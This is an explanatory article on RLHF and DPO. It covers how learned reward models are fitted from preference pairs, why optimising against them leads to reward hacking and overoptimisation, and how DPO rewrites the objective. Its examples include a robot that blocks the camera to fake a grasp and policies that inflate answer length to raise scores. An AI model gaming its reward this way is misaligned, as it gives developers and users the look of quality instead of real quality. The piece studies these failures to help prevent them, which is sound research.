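# Whether errors in a learned preference score endanger policy optimisation, and what direct optimisation changes

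## Preferences, learned scores and policies

Preference-based training uses human judgements about which of two outputs is better to shape an AI system's behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible response (for a language model) or action (for a robot). In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the human judgements to fit a function, called a reward model or learned score, that gives any single output a number. They then adjust the policy until its outputs get high numbers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites ChatGPT and Claude as successes of this two-stage method.

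The learned score only estimates the true reward, which is what people want. Where the estimate is too high, training the policy for a high score pushes it towards the overrated behaviour. One proposed remedy is to drop the score and train the policy directly on the human judgements. Whether that removes the error or only moves it depends largely on where the error came from, and therefore on the details of how the score is learned and how the policy is then trained.

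### Why people compare

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the two-stage method to modern neural networks, building on earlier work with much simpler tasks. One of its examples is a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Another is a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot, which the robot can't learn by imitation because nobody can demonstrate it. People can compare two clips and say which looks more like a backflip, and the policy learned to do one from 900 such comparisons, which took people less than an hour.

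Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same difficulty with scores for text, and their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. In the 2017 experiments, an artificial annotator with access to the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that a network had trouble fitting them. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

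Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs and a label for the one the annotator preferred. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare two of them. Contractors could also rate the clips equally good, or mark them as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old who is taking a girl to the beach the next day asks for tips. One model's summary says that he is going on a date with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous and excited. An annotator given two such summaries picks the one that better conveys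 the post to somebody who cannot read it.

### From comparisons to a learned score

Labels alone do not grade anything. To get from labels to a score, researchers need an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the worth of the two options. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

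Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. When the outputs are clips, Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards of each clip's steps and apply the formula to the totals.

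Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scale, because only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences. OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes shifting all the scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero. Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change the predictions.

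The learned score itself is a neural network, written r_φ, and for text it usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimising a cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the network currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the annotator preferred A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator preferred B, it is 1.31, and the resulting correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong. When many people judge the same pair, the best fit is the gap that reproduces their votes: 73 votes in 100 for A imply a gap of about 1.

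Most pairs get only one label, and then a wider gap always lowers the loss. Developers therefore have to limit overfitting by other means, such as penalising large weights or training for a single pass through the data. The InstructGPT team asked annotators to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the network overfitted even within one pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt as one unit solved this.

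### From the learned score to a policy

In the second stage, the learned score replaces the annotator's judgement. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. People don't have to judge most of these outputs. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. With 700 comparisons per task, they nearly matched the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise text. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only from examples.

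For language models the objective has a second term. Developers maximise

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response that the policy π gives to the prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the two have moved apart: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. If training raises the probability of some response from 2% to 20%, the log-ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 from its score.

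Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep texts coherent, since their annotators judged only style. Closeness to the training data is the reason that bears on errors in the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the constraint as keeping the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which is only a proxy for the reward model's accuracy. Two responses whose probabilities have risen by the same factor receive the same penalty, even if hundreds of comparisons support one score and none support the other. Overoptimisation can therefore still occur,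 in which further training moves the policy further from the reference while its true quality falls.

### Four things that "uncertainty" can mean

Researchers who call a reward model uncertain may mean any of four problems, and a fix for one may not help with another.

*Too few comparisons* is the simplest of them. A network fitted to a few hundred pairs might have turned out differently if fitted to another few hundred. Datasets this small are common in robotics. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), for example, used between 100 and 500 labelled pairs per task. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks gives a rough measure of the problem. Christiano and colleagues typically trained three predictors, each on a random resample of the data, and sent annotators the pairs on which the three disagreed most. They called this a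 crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The remedy is to collect more comparisons of the same kind.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help with *comparisons in the wrong places*. Annotators often compare samples from the reference policy, and training then moves the policy elsewhere, so even a very large dataset can contain nothing like the responses that the policy ends up producing. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the score only to comparisons from the start of training, the resulting player of the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues compared a summariser trained on a fixed set of comparisons with one for which they kept collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Annotators preferred the second summariser 71%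 of the time. On simpler tasks, where the policy only had to write in a certain style, collecting new comparisons during training made no difference, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

*A wrong model of how people choose* is a fault in the formula that would remain even with unlimited data from every part of the space. An and colleagues doubt that a person judges a clip by adding up or averaging its steps, since people may attend to one part and ignore the rest. They also show a learned reward that fails to track the true reward on a simulated hopping robot, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because too few comparisons could produce the same mismatch. The formula also makes a choice almost certain once the gap in reward is large, whereas people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps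 the predicted probability at 95%. Finally, the formula assumes that everyone shares one reward function. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Liu and colleagues warn that training as if all annotators shared the same preferences often skews a model towards the majority.

The last source of error is *wrong or inconsistent labels*. Annotators get tired, misread a response or interpret the instructions differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report 73% agreement among researchers and 77% between researchers and hired annotators. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other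 about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired annotators only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts disagreement even among annotators who make no mistakes, so 27% disagreement does not imply a 27% error rate. Two annotators who follow the formula on a pair with a reward gap of 1 will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A gap of about 1.6 on every pair would reproduce the InstructGPT figure without one mistaken label. We therefore cannot infer the flip rate, ε, which is the share of labels that point the wrong way, from agreement rates, because disagreements over close calls look the same in the data as those caused by mistaken clicks.

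Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into epistemic (from lack of knowledge) and aleatoric (from randomness in the data). *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models with uncertainty estimates, applies this division to the Bradley–Terry model, treating randomness in the labels as aleatoric and uncertainty about the fixed reward function as epistemic. Uncertainty from too few comparisons, or from comparisons in the wrong places, is therefore epistemic. The division assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, so it does not cover errors from a wrong model of how people choose. It also does not cover labels that are all wrong in the same direction. If annotators reliably mistake length for helpfulness, a bias that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists, they will agree with one another, and an ensemble fitted to their labels may well agree too. Any method that relies on disagreement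 to detect errors will miss errors of this sort.

### Two uses of "score", and three positions

The word "score" has two meanings here. A reward model's score is a number for one behaviour, such as a summary or a clip. An and colleagues, whose method is known as DPPO, also use the word for a number that grades a whole policy by how much closer its actions are to the behaviour people preferred than to what they rejected. DPPO can therefore maximise a score without a reward model. "Learned score" is the natural term for the reward model's number, and "policy score" for DPPO's.

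Researchers take three positions on what to do about the learned score. Some would remove it and train the policy directly on preference pairs. An and colleagues favour this because they doubt the score's accuracy, and Rafailov and colleagues mainly because they find the two-stage procedure complex and often unstable. Others keep the score and allow for its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, gives less weight to an action when an ensemble's estimates of its value differ or when human ratings of it vary. The third position is that the error remains either way, because a policy trained directly on preference pairs implies a reward of its own, and that reward comes from the same labels.

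## How an optimiser exploits errors in a learned score

An optimiser that searches for high scores finds overrated responses as well as good ones, and a harder search can find more of the overrated ones. Critics of the two-stage method therefore see the learned score as its weak point, even when the score predicts most human choices correctly.

### Selection favours overestimates

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which developers sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Suppose that the true rewards of the responses follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that each score equals the true reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages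 about 2.5, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5. True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, or about 1.8.

A developer who trusted this score would expect 3.5 and get 1.8. More search still helps, as the highest-scoring of 10 responses has a true reward of 1.1 on average and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When true reward and error are independent and normal, true reward makes up a fixed share of any gain in score, equal to Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)), so average true reward never falls as the score rises. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

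A different kind of error can make the true reward fall. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 of every 1,000 responses. The remaining one is flawed and has a true reward of −3, but the score ranks it above all the others. A search through 10 responses includes a flawed one about 1% of the time, which hardly matters. A search through 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the expected true reward is then −0.7, worse than picking a response at random. The expected true reward is highest when the search covers about 70 responses.

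| | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score: winner's expected score | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Noisy score: winner's expected true reward | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Rare flaw: chance that the winner is flawed | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Rare flaw: winner's expected true reward | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the score with the rare flaw ranks two random responses correctly about 99.8% of the time, compared with 75% for the noisy score. A developer who used held-out comparisons to choose between the two would pick the flawed one. That would be the right choice for a search through 100 responses, but a bad mistake for a search through 1,000. Average accuracy weights each error by how often it occurs under the reference policy, and optimisation changes how often each error occurs.

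### Where large errors come from

Training can easily leave large errors in a reward model. One reason is that optimisation produces out-of-distribution responses, meaning responses unlike any in the preference data. The score for these responses depends on how the network extrapolates, and it may be too high or too low. An underestimate does limited harm because the policy only moves away from a response that might have been good, but an overestimate leads the policy to produce the response more often. So even if the extrapolation errors averaged zero, the ones that shaped the policy would mostly be overestimates.

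The other reason is that a score can reward a feature that is only correlated with quality, such as length. If informative answers tend to be long, a network that rewards length will predict annotators' choices fairly well. But a policy can lengthen an answer without adding information, and this may be easier than finding more to say. Gao and colleagues also describe a case in which longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the network learns that longer is always better. Past some length this stops being true, but the training data has no examples that would correct the network. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

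Sometimes the error lies in the labels. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that learned from human feedback to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. From the camera's viewpoint this looked like a grasp, so a reward model that reproduced the annotators' judgements perfectly would still have rewarded it.

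### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues carried out the founding experiment. They needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of human annotators. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold model could score every response during optimisation, so they could see when its score, which the experiment treated as true reward, began to fall.

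They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n the divergence depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With a and b as fitted constants, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

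reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constant a reflects how fast the policy improves early on, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's own score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

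Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same at every size and *b* shrank smoothly as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline. More comparisons also raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for data size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

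A 6-billion-parameter policy did not seem to find the proxy's errors sooner than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, and the team cautions that none of its models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not extend to models that are.

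Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to out-of-distribution responses, because simple noise would lower the gains without ever reversing them. They infer this from the shape of the curves and did not sort the responses by type of error. Their set-up also leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want, since the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Real training has that difference, so the decline there may be larger than the one they measured. The proxies and the gold model also share the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may resemble each other more than a proxy's errors resemble a person's.

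The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the changed policy and retrain the reward model. If a and b stay constant from round to round, the reinforcement learning formula implies that k rounds add b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains. Retraining does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from simple noise, which is included in a.

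### Why a KL penalty may not help

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL divergence from its starting point, but did not change the gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The rare flaw shows how a KL penalty can fail. The policy that maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(score/β). Suppose the flawed responses all score 10. With β at 3, they make up 2.6% of the policy's output and the expected true reward is about 0.25. Their share rises to 12% with β at 2 and 93% with β at 1, and the true reward falls to 0.09 and then −2.7. No value of β does much better than 0.25, whereas best-of-n reached 2.0 with the same score. The size of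 the overestimate matters a great deal under the penalty because a response's probability depends exponentially on its score. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the margin by which a flawed response ranks first has no effect.

The protection a penalty can give therefore depends on how common extreme scores are. A distribution is light-tailed, like the normal, if the chance of a value above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy upper tail, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

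When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the starting policy by producing very high scores very rarely. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, a policy could raise the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of scores above a million to one in a million adds at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, either change would require about 1 nat. If errors produce the heavy tail, such a policy can get an enormous average score while its true reward stays where it started, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

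They also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without bound. They therefore examined the tails of two open-source reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of its scores on random strings of tokens was harder to classify. An automated search for unusually high-scoring strings found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so extreme scores may still exist.

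Heavy tails are therefore probably not what caused the decline in the 2022 experiment, unless OpenAI's reward models differed from the open ones in this respect. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depended on the true reward, and one of their examples shows that a little dependence is enough. In it, true reward is standard normal, and the score is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all of the highest scores belong to responses in that middle range with large positive errors, so even the strictest selection cannot push the expected true reward above 1.

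Capping the score would remove the tail. In the rare-flaw example, a cap at 3 with β at 0.5 gives an expected true reward of about 1.6. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but point out that a cap can introduce its own error. If a stock-trading agent's reward stops changing past some level of profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses.

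### Whether any imperfect score is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues look for a score that would be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. Otherwise the two functions are unhackable.

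Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher score never has a lower true value. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true value is lower. An incomplete score can therefore be safe if the parts it omits don't together outweigh any single part it includes.

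This works because the robot's options form a short list. A language model instead assigns probabilities, which can shift by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes all such gradual changes, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them treats all policies as equal. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither treats all policies as equal. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both. A biased coin that chooses between these two policies can produce any level of either reward between its worst and best, depending on the bias. Every other policy therefore matches this mixture at some bias under the first reward and at some bias under the second. If the two biases differed,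 a mixture halfway between them would beat that policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which cannot happen if the rewards are unhackable. The two biases are therefore the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem still applies when only policies that already do well are considered, because small changes are still possible around them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers have to limit the policies or the optimisation, or look for methods that do not optimise a reward. This is the most general argument for dropping the learned score, but it tells us little about any particular reward model because it applies equally to excellent and terrible scores. The definition counts every pair of policies that the score ranks wrongly, including pairs that training would never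 visit. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable score need not lead to actual hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising faulty, hand-written rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, uses a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It considers only scores that correlate with true reward under the reference policy, and it counts a score as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the score with the rare flaw in the selection example is hackable and the noisy score is not. A high correlation doesn't rule out hacking. With flawed responses scored at 10, the correlation is 0.92 for the flawed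 score and only 0.71 for the noisy one. Optimisation breaks the correlation because it makes the flawed responses common.

### Tests of recent reward models

Recent measurements suggest that harmful errors are still common. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave noticeably different scores to the same response. In their example with three options, the worst option also has the noisiest score, and a policy optimised on the noisy scores did worse than choosing at random in 39% of 1,000 simulated draws. The independent noise in the selection example never had this effect on average, because the errors were as large for good responses as for bad ones.

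Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 widely used reward models on prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. They measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct preference. Then they altered the prompts, for example with typing errors or an irrelevant web link, or altered the responses by swapping in synonyms, adding length or Markdown formatting, or translating them. On chat prompts, 21 of the 26 models failed the test. Changes to the responses did more damage than changes to the prompts, and synonyms and translation did the most. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. This matters for optimisation because a policy fully controls the style of its responses, so if the score shifts with wording or format, the policy can raise it without improving the content.

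To test whether the weakness carries over to policies, Zang and colleagues took the five reward models that did best on the chat test and the five that did worst. They used each to train two policies, one under normal conditions and one with the altered prompts and response styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies on logic, accuracy and depth, with instructions to ignore style. The worse a reward model did on the test, the more often its second policy lost to its first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing ten models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so the relationship is probably weaker for reward models in general. The comparison also measures how much quality a policy loses under the altered conditions, and a policy could lose little and still be mediocre.

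Developers may not be able to tell from a reward model's accuracy how well it will hold up under optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate judge often trains the worse policy. Its reward models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and name the better one, some of them after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold judge. The researchers trained policies with an online form of Direct Preference Optimization, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and training favours the story the judge picks.

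The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. At 4 billion parameters, training raised a reasoning judge's agreement from 60% to 83%. A policy trained with this judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point, a policy trained with an untrained version of the judge had reached 542. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the first policy would end up winning about 15% of comparisons against its peak version. A policy trained with a verdict-only judge of the same size peaked at 961, and verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Some reasoning judges also trained better policies when the researchers stopped the judges' own training early, when they were less accurate.

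These results depend heavily on the gold judge, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It is a verdict-only model, so it may make some of the same errors as the verdict-only judges and rate their policies too highly. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not explain the difference in results. The fall from 803 to 501 does not depend on that comparison, and it repeats the 2022 pattern with newer models. Larger judges helped here too, even beyond the size of the policy.

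### What the argument requires

Many errors are harmless. If a score overrates every response to a prompt by five points, the ranking and the policy stay the same. Best-of-n picks the same response under any distortion that keeps the responses in order. An optimiser can exploit an error only if the error varies from one response to another. Such variation is enough to make the selected responses worse than their scores predict. A decline in true reward requires something more, such as large overestimates that fall mainly on bad responses, or errors with heavy tails.

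The optimiser also has to be strong enough to find the overestimates. If the reference policy gives a flawed response one time in 1,000, making it the policy's only response takes a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A much smaller divergence can still do damage, since 1 nat is enough to raise the flawed response's share to about 22%. Reinforcement learning makes a response that earned a high score more likely at the next attempt, whereas best-of-n starts each search from the reference policy.

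Developers can choose how far to optimise against the learned score. All of the curves in the 2022 experiment rise before they fall, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the benefit. Skalse and colleagues concede that developers have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. But the peak is hard to find, because the proxy's score keeps rising beyond it and real training has no gold model to check against. Developers need fresh human judgements of the policy's current responses, which take time and money to collect.

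The argument would also apply without a separate score network, because any training that fits preferences imperfectly and keeps raising the probability of outputs the fit overrates would meet both conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that DPO and related methods, which train no reward model, deteriorate similarly at larger KL budgets.

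## Training a language model on preferences without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs with a single loss, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF, so in theory the two methods have the same goal. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in open-source projects when DPO appeared in May 2023. It took them until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

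### From the best policy back to the reward

The derivation begins by finding the best policy for a given reward. For a prompt x and any reward r, this is the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit inside one expectation, E[r − β log(π/π_ref)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

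This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its total,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

makes it a proper probability distribution. The only other change is an extra term, −log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

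π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Researchers knew this formula before DPO. It gave the shares of flawed responses under a KL penalty in the rare-flaw example. Developers can't easily use it to build a policy because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues use the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

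r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and β is 1. Response A has a reference probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0, and response B has a reference probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1. Z is 0.6 + 0.4e, or about 1.69, and the best policy gives A 36% of the time and B 64%. The logs of the ratios of these probabilities to the reference probabilities are −0.52 for A and 0.48 for B. Both are below the rewards by log Z, which is 0.52, so they still differ by 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers B is therefore 73%, the same as with the original rewards.

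Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality, as long as the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one of this form. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes DPO as training a reward model from a restricted class, with the policy as a byproduct. The restriction doesn't matter in theory, but the proof allows π to be any probability distribution, and a real network of limited size can't represent them all.

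### The loss and its gradient

The last step is to replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, π_θ, and to adjust its weights so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

and developers average it over all the pairs. It is the reward model's cross-entropy loss with the learned score r_φ(x, y) replaced by the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Both probabilities are easy to compute, since a language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code.

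Training changes the policy in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient for one pair is

∇loss = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the annotator would choose the rejected response. Training usually starts from the reference policy, where all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight approaches 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and 0 when it has a much lower one.

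If the log-ratio of policy to reference is +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one, the policy is about 150 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred response and about 1/150 as likely to give the rejected one. For a response of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of +5 means that each token has become about 5% more likely on average. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 73% and the gradient weight is 0.27. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the weight would be 0.73.

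The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so log-ratios of −5 and −15 give the same margin as 5 and −5. Lambert warns that the preferred response can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster.

With β at 0.5, the original log-ratios of +5 and −5 would give a margin of 5, a predicted preference of 99.3% and a weight of only 0.007. Log-ratios of +1 and −1 would be enough for the 73% prediction. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the preferences with smaller changes in its probabilities, which keeps it closer to the reference.

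The shrinking weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without such a weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by lowering the probability of responses that the model already almost never gives. Liu and colleagues describe another direct method from the same period, SLiC-HF, which stops correcting a pair once the preferred response's log-probability leads the rejected one's by a fixed margin.

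### What DPO removes and what it keeps

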